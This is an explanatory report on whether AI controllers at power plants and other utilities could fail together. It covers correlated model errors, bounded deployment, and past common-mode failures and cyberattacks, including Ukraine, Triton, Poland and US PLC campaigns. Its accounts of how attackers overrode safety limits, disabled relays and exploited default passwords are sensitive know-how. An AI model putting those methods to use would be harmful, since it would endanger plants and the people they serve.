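*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another set, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company tended to be more alike, but the more accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies. If that pattern holds, the models on the market may become less varied as they improve, even if the number of vendors grows.

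In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems to see how often they all failed at once. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), about two and a half times as many as the correlations between pairs of models would predict. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 problems, but it suggests that studies of pairs understate the risk of all models failing at once, which is the risk that matters for a grid. Agreement was even closer in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, worse than the best single model's 90.5%.

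*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) reports the newest measurements, from November 2026, of whether pairing models from different families helps. The study covered 15 models whose weights anyone can download. It used probes, simple classifiers that read from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true, and counted how often two models' probes accepted the same false claim. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

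This result may understate the benefit of diversity for industrial equipment. The probes made so many errors that about half of their joint errors would have happened by coincidence, and a lower correlation can't remove those. Equipment that fails once in a hundred years rarely fails together by coincidence. If q is 0.01, the same drop in correlation would cut joint failures by about 27%. Diversity may therefore prevent a larger share of joint failures among reliable systems than among unreliable ones, if the drop in correlation carries over to them.

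Switching vendors may do less to prevent simultaneous failures than switching models. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports a failure correlation of 0.92 between AI agents that share a model. Replacing one agent's model lowered the correlation in all six comparisons, but choosing the replacement from a different vendor did not lower it further. The experiment included only one replacement from the same vendor and one from a different vendor, which is too few to settle how a utility should buy AI.

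In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI models that graded the same material gave only about as much information as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) used this result to estimate a beta factor for AI in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* Assuming that each model misses a tenth of faults, they got about 0.46. They compare this with the 0.005 to 0.05 that IEC 61508 expects for electronic equipment of deliberately different designs.

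| Beta factor | Where it comes from | Chance that both units fail in a year (q = 0.01) | Compared with independent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No shared cause | 0.0001 | the same |
| 0.005 | Diverse electronics, low end | 0.00015 | 1.5 times |
| 0.05 | Diverse electronics, high end | 0.0006 | 6 times |
| 0.1 | The worked example above | 0.0011 | 11 times |
| 0.46 | Nine AI judges | 0.0046 | 46 times |

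The last row is the least reliable. Ghanem and Al-Bander themselves call the comparison indicative, since the models were grading text and nobody has measured a beta factor for AI in power stations. Language models learn from much the same public text, while a model that predicts pump wear may learn mostly from its own plant's sensors. Pump models at two plants could therefore have less in common than two language models, unless they come from the same vendor and share its code and updates. The measurements apply most directly to assistants that advise operators.

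Ordinary software has a milder form of the same problem. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program to one specification. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, seemingly because the programmers found the same parts of the task difficult. A plant that avoids AI therefore still shares some failures with other plants, so the fair comparison is between AI and the software it would replace.

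### Bounded deployment

If different models share mistakes, operators can also limit what each one can do. Thapa and colleagues call this bounded deployment. The operator restricts an AI system's authority, its connections to other systems and the damage it could cause. For example, the AI might be allowed to read data but not change settings, or to control equipment only through an intermediary that blocks certain commands. Staff would approve important actions, and engineers would keep a way to undo changes and return to a simpler system. Thapa and colleagues think this should be the default for any action that is high-risk, safety-critical or irreversible.

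In the grid example, suppose one model controls 40% of output, but an ordinary controller at each station stops it from changing that station's output by more than 10%. A fault that pushed every station it controls to that limit would remove 2.4 GW instead of 24 GW, and the reserves would cover the loss. A strict enough limit can therefore make up for a large market share. The limit has to come from equipment that doesn't depend on the AI, and the permitted change must not itself trip the station.

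Human approval is a weaker limit. In the grid scenario that Thapa and colleagues describe, the operator had the authority to refuse the bad recommendation but accepted it. Bounded deployment can also reduce the benefits of AI, since a model that can adjust a furnace by only 2% may save little fuel. Bounded deployment is still only a proposal, and there is little evidence on the danger it addresses. Only 23 of the 226 sources in the CSIRO review covered how AI failures spread between systems, and Thapa and colleagues say that such failures are hard to observe.

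### Could caution leave everyone with one supplier?

Slow adoption could make correlated failure worse if it left fewer AI products on the market. Reed and colleagues observe that regulation of AI that operates physical processes tends to rely on testing and certification before use. Large vendors can spread the cost of certification over more customers than small ones can, so a demanding process might leave only one approved product. In the grid example, if that process cut AI's share of output from 40% to 10% but also cut the number of models from ten to one, the largest loss from a fault in one model would rise from 2.4 GW to 6 GW.

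Certification should also make faults rarer, so the comparison depends on how much rarer. If each of the ten uncertified models has a serious fault once a century, the grid has one about every ten years, and the reserves cover it as long as two models don't fail together. If the certified model has a serious fault once every thousand years, the grid goes centuries without one and then loses twice as much power as its reserves can replace. Some governments might accept that trade-off for a small grid that its neighbours could help restart. The case is weaker for a large grid, whose failure could stop water pumps and hospitals over a wide area.

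The objection is strongest against a costly approval process and weaker against the unplanned delay that occurs when plants wait for old equipment to wear out. But unplanned delay could also favour one supplier if cautious managers all wait and then buy whatever the early adopters bought. Governments could counter this by limiting any one supplier's share or by making approval cheaper for a second product.

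### Could AI stop failures from spreading?

Others might object that AI would prevent more large failures than it caused. Darius and colleagues imagine a grid with AI agents that help prevent such failures. One agent detects that a transmission line is about to overload and changes the output of nearby power stations before the overload spreads. Another watches the control data and tries to tell technical faults from cyberattacks. Cascades can move faster than an operator can follow, so a quick and accurate system could be very useful. But the scenario assumes that the agents work, so their success in it is not evidence that they would work on a real grid.

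Thapa and colleagues describe how protective AI might instead make things worse. An attacker who learns which readings a protective model classifies as dangerous could manipulate readings to cause needless shutdowns. Several protective systems in one area could also react to each other. If one disconnects a power line and this overloads another line, a second system may disconnect that line too. Conventional protection can do this as well, so the possibility alone doesn't show that AI would be worse.

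Even an excellent system of this kind would help mainly with cascades, where there is time to intervene between failures. If a shared fault trips 24 GW of generation in the same second, that loss alone is eight times the reserves. AI could not prevent it, but might limit what follows, for instance by quickly choosing which customers to disconnect.

Protective AI also needs to differ from the AI it protects against. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, two checkers that each miss a tenth of faults would together miss 1% if their errors were independent. But Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that checkers from one model family share nine-tenths of their misses, so about 9% of faults would escape them all, however many a plant installed. For a group as varied as the nine judges, which came from seven model families, they estimate that up to 4.6% would still escape. For the most important checks, they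 recommend a fixed rule that involves no learning, such as a conventional controller that refuses any command outside set limits. Many plants already have equipment that works this way and could keep it when they add AI.

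## Have shared software or settings caused simultaneous failures before?

Grids have already lost many generators at once to a shared flaw, with no AI involved. The best-documented case happened in Southern California on 16 August 2016, when the Blue Cut wildfire reached a group of high-voltage lines and caused a short circuit on one of them at 11:45 a.m. Protective equipment cleared the fault in about 42 milliseconds, as designed. Many solar farms stopped producing even though they all still had a live connection to the grid. The grid lost 1,178 megawatts (MW), roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

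### Solar farms that misread the grid

Most of the loss came from a false frequency reading, according to the *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid. Inverters convert the direct current from solar panels to the grid's alternating current, which runs at 60 hertz in America. They calculate the grid's frequency from the shape of the voltage wave. The short circuit distorted that wave for an instant, and one model of inverter calculated a frequency below 57 hertz, although the true frequency never fell below 59.867 hertz.

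At 57 hertz those inverters disconnected within 10 milliseconds and then waited about five minutes before returning. They accounted for about 700 MW of the lost output. Inverters that paused because the voltage had dropped by more than 10% accounted for about another 450 MW, and these took about two minutes to return to full output. About 100 MW more tripped for reasons the manufacturers had not yet found.

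The shared flaw was partly in a NERC standard. One of its tables gave "instantaneous trip" for frequencies of 57 hertz or less, and manufacturers took this to mean that their inverters had to disconnect. NERC recommended clarifying that generators may disconnect at those frequencies if they need to protect their equipment, but don't have to.

Nobody lost power, because other generators on the western grid made up the difference, and the frequency recovered in about seven minutes. The investigators also simulated a larger loss and found that a single fault could make about 7,200 MW of solar power pause. If all of it disconnected instead, which they thought highly unlikely, the frequency would fall far enough for automatic equipment to start cutting off customers.

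The manufacturer's remedy was to make the inverters wait five seconds before acting on a low frequency and two seconds before acting on a high one. A distortion lasting a few hundredths of a second is over by then. The change was urgent because similar losses had happened seven more times by May 2017.

It fixed only one of the flaws. NERC's *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2018) describes another loss of solar power, after a fire in October 2017. Owners had by then corrected most of the inverters with the frequency problem, and other settings caused the new loss. NERC (2021) reported that Texas lost more than 1,100 MW of solar power in May 2021, some of it up to 200 miles from the original fault. *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection*, from WECC, which oversees reliability on the western grid, describes four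 more losses in 2024. The largest followed a routine fault and took out 1,046 MW across 28 generating units, about as much power as was lost in the Blue Cut fire eight years earlier.

### The 50.2 hertz problem

Germany found a similar flaw before it caused a blackout. European grids run at 50 hertz. Connection rules from 2005 and 2006 required small generators to switch off immediately if surplus power pushed the frequency up to 50.2 hertz. That made sense when solar power was negligible. But by 2012, according to Döring, of the consultancy Ecofys, Germany had about 31 gigawatts (GW) of solar power, around 70% of it on the low-voltage network where the rule applied.

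On a sunny day, a small surplus could therefore have switched off a large part of the country's solar power at once, turning the surplus into a severe shortage. *Grid-related ancillary services*, from the German economics ministry (BMWi), compares the capacity at risk to 9 to 13 large power stations, while the European grid's reserves could cover 3 GW. If a large station produces about 1 GW, the loss would have been three to four times the reserves.

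Buying inverters from many manufacturers gave no protection, because they had all followed the same rule. The trigger was rare, but it did occur in November 2006, when a disturbance split the European grid and the frequency in its north-eastern part rose well above 50.2 hertz. Germany still had little solar power then.

The remedy was to replace the single threshold with a gradual response, so that a refitted inverter reduces its output as the frequency rises from 50.2 to 51.5 hertz. Clean Energy Wire quotes Bernd Engel, a grid specialist, describing this as continuous throttling. Some older inverters could only switch on or off, so engineers could give them different switch-off frequencies so that they would drop out a few at a time. *System Stability Regulation*, the grid operators' page about the refit, mentions frequency values for individual inverters.

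Refitting the systems took years. *Retrofitting of PV systems to solve 50.2 Hz problem planned* (2011) put their number at about 315,000, excluding small roofs on family homes. *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011), from the German grid technical body FNN, estimated the cost at €65 million to €175 million, or roughly €200 to €560 per system. The government made the refit compulsory in July 2012 and gave the industry three years to complete it. By August 2014 it had reached 200,000 installations, but pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200,000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014) reports that one group of 90,000 had run late because grid companies, owners, installers and manufacturers all had to take part.

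### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells a program called Falcon that monitors computers for intruders. On Windows it runs deep inside the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a small file of detection rules that used 21 input fields. The program on customers' computers could supply only 20, so it tried to read memory it shouldn't have, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike had sent out four earlier files of the same kind that spring without visible trouble.

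About 8.5 million computers crashed in the CrowdStrike outage. Nadeau's *Recent CrowdStrike outage* puts that at nearly 1% of all Microsoft systems, but the crashes disrupted airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency call centres. CrowdStrike's customers were typically large organisations, so the share of computers affected greatly understated the share of important services affected.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which spared any computer that had been off or offline until then. For most of the rest, someone had to start the machine in a special mode, delete the file and restart it. Some services had fallbacks. CIS's *Monitoring and Support During the CrowdStrike Falcon Outage* describes how a security centre for US state and local governments checked that backup procedures at 911 call centres were working.

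#### Offices and control rooms

If caution limits the spread of failures, the CrowdStrike update should have hit offices much harder than control rooms. It probably did, but nobody seems to have counted the failures in each. There are no known blackouts or losses of water supply from the update. *OT Considerations for the Global CrowdStrike Microsoft Outage*, from Industrial Defender, which sells security for industrial networks, treats a crash on the plant floor as a possibility rather than something that had happened.

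Manufacturing fared worse. ABI Research's *Malfunctioning CrowdStrike Update Brings the Digital World to a Halt* lists it among the sectors where operations came to a standstill, and Business Insider reported at the time that Tesla had paused some production lines in Texas and Nevada. These reports don't show how far the update got into control systems, because a factory can stop when its ordering or parts-tracking system is down, even if every controller on the floor still works.

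Several things would have protected a control room, and only some of them count as slow adoption. Programmable logic controllers don't run Windows, so Falcon could not crash them. Operators' screens often do run Windows, as Industrial Defender points out, and a plant that lost them could have had a boiler loop still running that nobody could see. But some plants had never installed Falcon on those computers, and others kept them off the internet, so the update couldn't reach them. The outage is consistent with the idea that slow adoption protects against shared failures, but it is weak evidence without a comparison between plants that had Falcon in the control room and similar plants that didn't.

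CrowdStrike let customers stay a version or two behind on its main program so that others would find the bugs first. This gave no protection in this case because, according to the company's own review, the setting did not cover the rule files, which went to everyone at once. Customers who had chosen to update slowly could therefore still crash at the same time as the rest.

CrowdStrike's main remedy was to send such files out in phases, starting with a small group of computers, and to give customers control over when they receive them. Phasing works well for this kind of fault because the computers crashed almost immediately. If the company had started with 1% of the affected machines and watched them for an hour, it would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million.

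#### The airline with old software

Nobody has produced evidence for the popular story that Southwest Airlines kept flying that day because its computers still ran Windows 3.1, which dates from 1992. The technology site OSnews traced the story to a joke on social media, which news sites then backed up with an old newspaper article. That article said only that some of Southwest's systems looked as if they had been designed on Windows 95.

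The Associated Press reported that Southwest and Alaska Airlines did not use CrowdStrike, and both had few cancellations. Variety among suppliers protected Southwest. The age of its software didn't matter, because an airline with new computers and a different security product would have been just as safe. Old software had hurt Southwest in December 2022, when its crew-scheduling system could not keep up after a winter storm and the airline cancelled nearly 17,000 flights.

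### Driverless cars in a power cut

The clearest case of one learned AI system failing in many places at once comes from transport. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put out many of the city's traffic lights. Waymo had trained its driverless taxis to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but many of the taxis stopped at junctions and stayed there, blocking traffic. Waymo suspended the service until the next day.

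According to Waymo, its cars sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm their choice at a traffic light that has lost power. Occasional requests are manageable, but that evening so many cars sent them at about the same time that a queue formed and the cars had to wait. Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day, so the driving software could often handle them. The delays arose because the cars ran identical software, lights were out across a large part of the city, and a limited number of people were available to respond.

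Advisory AI in plants could run into the same bottleneck. If one model advised operators at fifty substations and a storm lowered its confidence at all of them, it could send fifty requests to the same few engineers. Waymo had introduced the confirmation step as a precaution when its fleet was small. It responded to the problem by giving the cars information about power cuts across the city, so that they could act more decisively, and by revising its emergency procedures. The update to the cars went to the whole fleet, as the original software had.

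### The outages of November 2026

A series of failures at large American organisations between 12 and 17 November 2026 looked at first like a single event. Hochstein (2026), in *Incidents in the news*, collected what the organisations and the press said about each failure.

| Date | What failed | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft's email and other office services | A hidden Windows defect that appeared under heavy load |
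| 13 November | The network behind US air traffic control | Probably the installation of a new router |
| 13 November | Workday, which runs payroll for other companies | Services at a backup site wrote to the live databases |
| 16 November | Payments at JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| 17 November | The National Security Agency's (NSA) classified network | A software patch |
| 17 November | Apple Pay, iCloud and other Apple services | A faulty internal update |
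| 13 to 17 November | Anthropic, United Airlines and Marriott | No detailed cause published |

None of the reports described a cyberattack, and the known causes have no component in common. Downdetector, a website that collects complaints about failed services, received 6.4 million from the US that week, four times the usual number. But its research director told Gioino (2026), in *‘The whole internet screams at once’*, that the timing looked like coincidence. Downdetector normally sees a little more than one large outage a week. If large outages occurred at random at that rate, four or more would fall in the same week once or twice a year.

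Senator Mark Warner offered another explanation, that organisations were rushing to patch flaws which AI tools now find faster than people can fix them. Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, cites a report that bank executives and the NSA had told Congress much the same. The headline goes further than the evidence, because even on this account AI only found the flaws, and the hurried patches caused the outages. Hochstein found explicit reports of such patching only for the NSA. Officials denied that the NSA's trouble was connected to the other outages (Matishak, 2026, *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*). As of 18 November, it was not known whether AI or a person had found the flaw behind the NSA's patch (Matishak, 2026, *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*).

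The Microsoft outage was a common-mode failure, since one defect cut off customers in more than 70 countries for nearly a day. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) describes three conditions that coincided: maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to the email gateways, and North American use was at its daily peak. The gateways should have handled the load, but the defect made them stop responding. The service then automatically moved their traffic elsewhere, and Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) describes the result as a cascading failure.

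Phased updates would not necessarily have caught this defect. A software fix introduced it, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft Traces Outlook Outage to Gateway Fix and Teams Routing Shift* (2026) reports that Microsoft saw no ill effects for more than three months after the fix began rolling out. Phasing catches faults that appear while the early group is being monitored, so a fault that appears only under an unusual load or in a hard frost can still reach every site.

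The air traffic failure, which grounded flights across the country for four or five hours, counts against the view that old equipment is safe. In *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade*, Berger and Rose (2026) report that early findings pointed to a contractor updating old technology at a remote site. The old equipment had kept working until someone had to connect something new to it. Plants with controllers from the 1990s will eventually have to do the same, whether or not they adopt AI.

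The table includes no electricity or water companies. Storms cut power to about a million American homes and businesses at Thanksgiving, according to *Map Shows States Worst Hit by Power Outages* (King, 2026).

### Has AI ever failed at many utilities at once?

There is no documented case of learned AI failing at several utilities at once. Of the failures described here, only Waymo's clearly involved a learned system controlling equipment. The inverters followed fixed thresholds. An ordinary programming error caused the CrowdStrike crashes, although the company advertises its use of machine learning.

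The lack of AI cases is only mildly reassuring. Closed-loop AI still seems rare, so it has had little opportunity to fail at many plants at once, and a utility that took bad advice from a model might record the result as operator error. The inverter cases are a better guide to what could happen, because automatic equipment at many sites reacted in the same way to the same signal. Engineers would find it harder to locate and change the threshold in a learned controller.

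### Would slower adoption have prevented these failures?

Slower adoption would have made some of them smaller, but it would rarely have removed the flaw.

| Case | What the sites shared | Effect of slower adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Cut fire | An inverter model and common settings | A smaller loss, with the flaw still in place |
| 50.2 hertz | A connection rule | More time to change the rule before it became dangerous |
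| CrowdStrike | A rule file sent to everyone | Protection for those without the product, none for those who only delayed new versions |
| Waymo | Driving software and remote staff | Fewer stalled cars and a shorter queue |
| Microsoft, 2026 | A defect in the email gateways | Little, since Microsoft decides when to update its own servers |
| Air traffic network, 2026 | One national network | Probably none, as ageing equipment was part of the problem |

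The solar cases are the best evidence for slow adoption. Both flaws were harmless while solar power was scarce and became dangerous as it grew, which roughly fits the earlier calculation about one model's share of the grid. But delaying solar power for a decade would have been a very expensive way to avoid a bad threshold that cost a few hundred euros per system to correct.

The remedies were mostly cheap by comparison, and they worked by keeping devices from all reacting at once. California's inverters now wait before they act on a strange reading, Germany's respond gradually, and CrowdStrike's files no longer reach every customer in the same hour. Each remedy suits a particular kind of trigger, so a plant would need more than one. Phased updates don't change a threshold that every device already has, and a faulty file can crash devices even if their thresholds are staggered. Varied suppliers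 helped the airlines in 2024 but not Germany, where the flaw was in a rule that every supplier followed.

Correcting a flaw after installation is much harder in long-lived equipment. At least one manufacturer told NERC that 40% of its installed inverters would need major changes or replacement to keep supplying current when the voltage dropped. Some inverters came from companies that no longer existed, and engineers might have had to rebuild dismantled test laboratories.

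This somewhat supports waiting before installing AI in equipment that will stay in place for 15 years, provided someone uses the time to run the right tests. After the Blue Cut fire, manufacturers played recordings of the distorted voltage into their inverters and reproduced the false reading. They could have run the same test with recordings of earlier faults before selling the inverters.

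## Do less automated plants withstand attacks better?

Simple equipment has helped plants recover from attacks more often than it has kept attackers out. The evidence comes mainly from a few well-documented attacks since 2015. None is known to have involved AI in a plant's controls, so they are better evidence about old equipment than about avoiding AI.

People who call old plants safer may be thinking of any of three protections:

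| Protection | Why it helps | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Outsiders have no network route to the controls. | Whatever staff and contractors carry in, and any connection the owner has forgotten |
| Non-digital equipment, such as a hand lever or a hard-wired relay | It has no software for an attacker to change. | The digital equipment around it |
| No AI | There is no model to corrupt or mislead. | Every ordinary weakness in the digital controls |

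How much AI a plant uses doesn't determine whether attackers can reach its controls. Attackers may be able to reach a 20-year-old programmable logic controller (PLC) through an attached modem and change its program, even though it has no AI. A new factory that uses AI throughout could keep its controls behind a one-way gateway.

### Ukraine, 2015 and 2016

On 23 December 2015, attackers opened circuit breakers at more than 50 substations in Ukraine, and about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies lost power. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) traces the break-in to deceptive emails, the earliest of which may have been sent 19 months earlier. By the day of the attack, the intruders could operate the companies' own control systems remotely. Operators at one company watched the cursor move across the screen and open the breakers.

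The attackers also tried to slow the recovery. They disabled the devices that let control rooms operate the breakers remotely, erased computers, flooded a call centre with calls and scheduled backup power supplies to switch off. The companies took their control systems offline and sent engineers to the substations to work the breakers by hand. Power returned within six hours. The 30 substations that one company first reported were out for three hours, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS and the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing security information (E-ISAC).

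Bakalinskyi and McDonough (2025), in *Ukraine’s wartime experience provides blueprint for infrastructure protection*, argue that Ukraine's grid recovered faster because it lacked digitalisation, although nobody had designed it with that in mind. They exaggerate when they call the outage nationwide, but they are probably right about the recovery. Lecture notes from LMU (2026) also credit the grid's manual controls. The engineers needed a way to close each breaker by hand and enough people who knew how. A highly digital company could keep both, and Bakalinskyi and McDonough favour modern systems with manual fallbacks over a return to old equipment.

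Manual operation was a heavy burden, though. More than two months later, the companies still couldn't operate the breakers remotely. Keeping one person at each of 50 substations around the clock would take 210 people working 40-hour weeks, without allowing for holidays or illness.

A second attack, in December 2016, cut off roughly a fifth of Kyiv's electricity for about an hour. This time malicious software sent the commands to the breakers itself. Staff again restored power by switching equipment manually. But Joe Slowik, then at the industrial security company Dragos, argued in 2019 that the attackers had expected this. Their software also tried to disable protective relays, the devices that disconnect a line when the current becomes dangerous. If that had worked, engineers hurrying to reconnect lines by hand could have damaged the unprotected equipment. The attempt failed because the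 attackers made mistakes. If Slowik is right, a manual fallback can become part of an attacker's plan, and staff need a way to check the protection before they reconnect lines.

### An attack on a safety system

In the 2017 attack known as Triton, intruders got into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, the equipment that is supposed to work when everything else fails, and tried to install their own code. The controllers detected an inconsistency and shut the plant down safely, which the attackers seem not to have wanted at that stage. If they had gained control of the safety system, they could later have let the process become dangerous with nothing to stop it.

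The plant had already tripped once, about two months earlier. Staff mistook that for an equipment fault and restarted the plant with the attackers still inside. The second shutdown led to the investigation that found them.

These safety controllers were digital, and the plant had connected them to a network that the attackers could reach. They also had a physical key switch that could block changes to the program, but someone had left it in the position that allows changes. This cheap mechanical part could have stopped a very sophisticated attack if staff had used it properly. An older safety system made of hard-wired relays would have had no program to change, though it would also have been harder to test and adjust.

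### Attacks that began in the office

In March 2019, attackers infected office computers around the world at Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with about 35,000 employees. They used ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays. The company's smelters kept running close to normal with more manual work. But the division that shapes aluminium into parts for customers produced about half its usual output in the first days, partly because it could no longer see its orders.

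Employees worked from printed orders, and some sites called on older and retired workers who remembered how to manage without computers. The company refused to pay and restored its systems from backups over several weeks. The attack cost it around $70 million. Manual methods kept part of the business going, but workers who can run furnaces by hand still need order information to know what to make.

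Colonial Pipeline, which carried nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast, stopped its whole pipeline in May 2021 after ransomware hit its office network. There was no evidence that the attackers had reached the pipeline's controls, but the company feared that the attack would spread. It paid a ransom of about $4.4 million and began restarting the pipeline after five days. Many petrol stations ran out of fuel during the shutdown, partly because of panic buying.

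Colonial ran one section of its pipeline manually for a limited time. But in 2022 the US pipeline safety regulator proposed fining the company nearly $1 million, mostly for allegedly failing to plan properly for a manual shutdown and restart. Better separation between the office and pipeline networks might have helped more than older equipment. If the company had been confident that an attack could not spread from one to the other, it would have had less reason to shut the pipeline down.

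### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, in cold, snowy weather, attackers tried to damage equipment across Poland's energy sector. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national incident response team, describes attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms and on a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers.

At the farms, the attackers ruined the controllers that linked each site to the local grid company. The grid companies could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely, but the farms kept generating. The attackers had enough access that they might have stopped generation too. According to CERT Polska, even that would not have destabilised the Polish grid, so part of the protection came from the small size of the sites compared with the whole system.

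The equipment's simplicity did not make it especially secure. Much of it still had its default password. Newer versions of one controller's software could check whether an update was genuine, but no site with this feature had turned it on, and a known flaw would have let attackers bypass it anyway. Some operators' computers escaped damage because their password differed from the one the attackers knew.

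At the large heat plant, the attackers had been stealing information for months before they tried to erase its computers. Security software of the same general kind as CrowdStrike's Falcon detected the attempt and blocked it. A plant without such software would have been safe from Falcon's faulty 2024 update but might have lost its data in this attack.

A smaller heat plant, which served about 50,000 people, fared worse. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* explains that the attackers stopped several of its PLCs, which shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system. They had reached the plant from a wind farm, through a private mobile network that a grid company used to communicate with many sites. The plant's link to that network was not visible from the internet, so an ordinary search for exposed equipment would have missed it.

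Operators began resetting the controllers and reloading their programs from backups while the attacker was still in the network. They restored the plant quickly enough that no customer lost heat or electricity. Contractors were doing maintenance that day, so plant staff at first assumed that one of them had made a mistake. CERT Polska suspected an attack only because it knew about the other attacks. The recovery depended on good digital backups as well as alert staff, but resetting the controllers erased records that investigators needed.

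CERT Polska found similar settings on private mobile networks elsewhere in Poland and believes they are common abroad. An owner who thinks a plant is isolated may therefore be wrong, especially if another company runs part of the network.

### Controllers on the open internet

The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory issued with six other agencies, describes a campaign against American PLCs that began by March 2026. The attackers connected directly to controllers that owners had left exposed to the internet. The targets included waterworks, energy companies and local government. The attackers altered the controllers' programs and the readings on operators' screens, which in a few cases disrupted operations and cost the victims money.

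Some changes were more dangerous than a shutdown. At one site, the attackers kept the ordinary program running but overrode the part that held the process within safe limits. The FBI and its partners also found changes that disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so equipment could become unsafe without operators knowing. Manual operation is a poor defence against this unless someone notices that the screen is wrong. A mechanical pressure gauge next to the pipe would help if someone checked it in person.

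The agencies advise owners to take controllers off the open internet and, for one manufacturer's products, to set the physical switch on the controller to its normal running position. Much the same switch setting would have hindered the Triton attackers nine years earlier.

The affected controllers are fairly simple devices, and many small waterworks that use them have few staff and little other automation. An earlier campaign by a related group, starting in November 2023, compromised at least 75 devices. These attacks suggest that neither simplicity nor the absence of AI is enough to protect a plant.

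In late July 2026, attackers struck more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota within two days. *Minnesota IT officials disclose 'coordinated cyberattack'* (Vicens, 2026) reports that the state's IT agency knew of no city asking residents to change how they used water. *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (AP, 2026) reports attacks on nine systems in Michigan, all of which an official said were operating safely. The attacks resembled earlier ones that officials had blamed on groups linked to Iran, but that doesn't establish who was responsible. The attacks also show that attackers can hit many small sites at once even if the sites share no AI.

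A British generator reportedly went offline for four days that same month. Zeljka Zorz (2026), in *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*, attributes both the length of the outage and the suspicion of Iran to the Telegraph's sources. The energy minister confirmed only that a cyber incident had affected a "small-scale energy generator". The incident did not noticeably affect the country's supply, presumably because other generators covered the loss. Nobody has published how the attackers got in or how the staff restarted the plant, so the case is not evidence for or against old equipment.

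### Isolation helped most

Better isolation would have helped in nearly every case detailed enough to judge. Non-digital equipment helped less often, and mostly after the attackers had got in.

| Case | What better isolation might have done | What non-digital equipment did or could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 and 2016 | Kept intruders away from the breakers | Made recovery faster |
| Triton, 2017 | Kept intruders away from the safety controllers | Blocked the new code, if staff had turned the key |
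| Norsk Hydro, 2019 | Slowed the spread between sites | Kept some production going |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Given the company confidence to keep pumping | Kept one section running briefly |
| Poland, 2025 | Closed the route into the smaller heat plant | Little that is known |
| US controllers, 2026 | Prevented most of the attacks | Blocked program changes on some models |

Surveys by SANS, a security training company, also suggest that connections matter most. *New SANS Report Warns of Rising Gap* (SANS Institute, 2025) found that unauthorised access from outside accounted for half of all incidents. In a commentary on a 2026 report by Dragos, SANS claims that a network's structure determined how far the same intrusions got, more than its tools or staffing did. Both organisations sell services to industrial companies, but the public cases suggest the same thing.

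Avoiding AI made no known difference in any of these attacks, which counts against the broad belief that a plant without AI is hard to attack. The attacks don't refute the argument for a firebreak, which concerns faults in AI that many plants share. AI could still weaken a plant's isolation if the plant opened a new connection to a cloud service to use it. Most of the danger would come from the new connection, which the plant could avoid by running the model on site.

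These cases are also a biased sample. Failed attacks would probably never make the news, whether the plant was old and isolated or modern and well defended. Attackers also choose their targets, so a plant with no reported attacks may never have been targeted. A proper test would compare attempted attacks on similar plants with different equipment, but companies rarely publish that information.

### Does Japan's analogue equipment protect it?

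Some people extend the argument to a whole country and say that Japan is safer because it has kept so much analogue equipment. The idea has some technical basis, because a remote attacker can't reprogram a dial gauge or a hard-wired relay, and a plant with many of them has fewer parts that an intruder could change.

Japan's reputation for old technology, however, comes largely from the fax machines and floppy disks in its offices, so it is weak evidence about the controls in its power stations and factories, many of which are highly automated. Cyberattacks have also disrupted Japanese industry. In March 2022, Toyota halted all 14 of its Japanese factories for a day after a cyberattack on one supplier. In July 2023, ransomware stopped container handling at the port of Nagoya for more than two days.

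In September 2025, ransomware disabled the brewer Asahi's ordering and shipping systems and interrupted production at its Japanese factories. Staff went back to taking orders by phone, by fax and on paper, so the company could still deliver some of its products. As at Norsk Hydro, old methods kept the company operating at a reduced rate but did not prevent the attack.

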